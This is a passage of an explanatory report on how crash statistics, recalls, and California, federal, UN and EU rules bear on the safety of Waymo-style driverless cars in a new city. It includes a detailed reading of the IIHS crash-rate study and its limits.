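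A second recall followed in June, covering 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A city's roadworks change from week to week, so a map made before launch may not show them.

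### What crash rates show about a new city

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for IIHS. The study is a preprint. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas people often don't report their crashes at all, so the raw numbers are not comparable. The researchers therefore worked through the reports of all driverless-car companies from July 2021 to December 2024:

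1. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They excluded incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description. This left 736.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They kept 159, including doubtful cases.

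Sixty-four of these crashes involved Waymo cars with no driver. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles this way, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). The comparison leaves out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
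|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Waymo and human drivers divide their miles differently between the cities, but this explains only a small part of the gap between their rates. If human drivers had Waymo's mix of cities, their rate would be 3.84 instead of 4.06, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower. The researchers could not make a similar correction for speed limits, wet roads or darkness, because they had no mileage figures for those conditions.

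The study has other weaknesses. The judgments about which crashes people would report are subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions. Waymo supplied its own mileage. Almost half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which partly explains why its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. But the researchers counted doubtful crashes against Waymo, and studies using other methods reached similar results. Together, these findings are good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in the places and years studied.

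The study is much weaker evidence about a city that Waymo has just entered. Austin was the newest of the four cities, and Waymo's crash rate there was 3% or 4% higher than the human rate, depending on rounding. With only two crashes, a standard 95% interval runs from about one-eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate, so the data don't show whether Waymo drove better or worse than humans in Austin. At its overall rate, Waymo would have one such crash about every 780,000 miles, and it drove only 555,000 miles in Austin during the study.

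Serious crashes take even longer to measure. Human drivers in the study had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would average 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over the same distance. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below the human one.

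An average can also hide weaknesses in particular situations. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads. None happened on a freeway, so the results provide no evidence about the freeway roadworks that led to the second recall. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

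Average crash rates from earlier cities are a useful starting estimate for a new one, especially if its streets and weather resemble those of Phoenix or Los Angeles. They are least useful for the conditions that make the new city different. Until the cars have driven enough miles there to estimate a crash rate, a company can learn more from frequent warning signs, such as hard braking, cars that stop and can't continue, and requests for remote help. None of these measures safety directly, so the company has to check that they correlate with crashes.

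### Permission in California and under federal law

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main changes to California's rules for driverless vehicles, adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Companies must also prepare a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operation.

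The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. A system that crashed twice as often as human drivers would still have about a two-in-three chance of completing 50,000 miles without a police-reportable crash. The announcement also sets this distance for each phase, not each city. Most of the evidence about a new city therefore has to come from the safety case.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, instead of only granting full permission or suspending it. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door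 to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The rules also require companies to report mileage, system failures and hard braking, which supplies some of the data that the IIHS researchers lacked.

The federal government acts mostly after vehicles are on the road. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. Since 2021, it has also required driverless-car companies to report crashes. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location too, because Waymo is the only company that publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate.

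### UN and EU approval

In June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. They require a manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists supporting duties, including an audited safety management system, credible simulations, continuous monitoring and a recorder for safety data. According to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks.

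The same requirements exist in two legal forms. The first is a regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members include Japan, Britain and the EU countries. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The second falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. That agreement has no mutual recognition, and each member would have to put the requirements into its own law.

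The 1958 version is not yet in force. The United Nations sent the draft to member countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will become binding at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The EU already has its own approval procedure for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) introduced the procedure, and its current version dates from March 2026.

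Mutual recognition makes the wording of the ODD very important. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT, the required level of safety applies within the system's defined ODD. If a manufacturer defined the ODD only as "city streets in daylight", the definition would fit Karlsruhe and many cities abroad equally well. It would not mention the size of the cars, which caused the most trouble for the detector trained on KITTI.

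### Approving conditions and approving a model

A regulator can limit the conditions in which a system operates or certify a particular version of the model. European aviation leans towards certifying a version, since the maker freezes the model before approval and needs approval for later changes. California leans towards limiting conditions. Its permits allow a company to operate in stated conditions, which the DMV can narrow without deciding what is wrong with the software.

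In its flood recall, for example, Waymo defined the defective product as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". Those changes were to the maps and the permitted driving conditions, so a system could be defective in one operational design domain (ODD) and acceptable in a smaller one without retraining. Approving the model's weights alone would not distinguish these two cases.

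Limiting the conditions in which a car may drive is quick and easy to reverse, and people can understand a rule such as "no fast roads during flood warnings". But it protects only against dangers somebody has thought to list. These limits, known as the operational design domain (ODD), also stay the same when the company installs a new model, even though the old model's crash record no longer describes the model on the road. A certificate for one version of the model, by contrast, can remain valid while the city changes.

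A company entering a new city needs to record the software version and the conditions for every result, and to repeat the tests for its existing cities when it changes software that the cities share.
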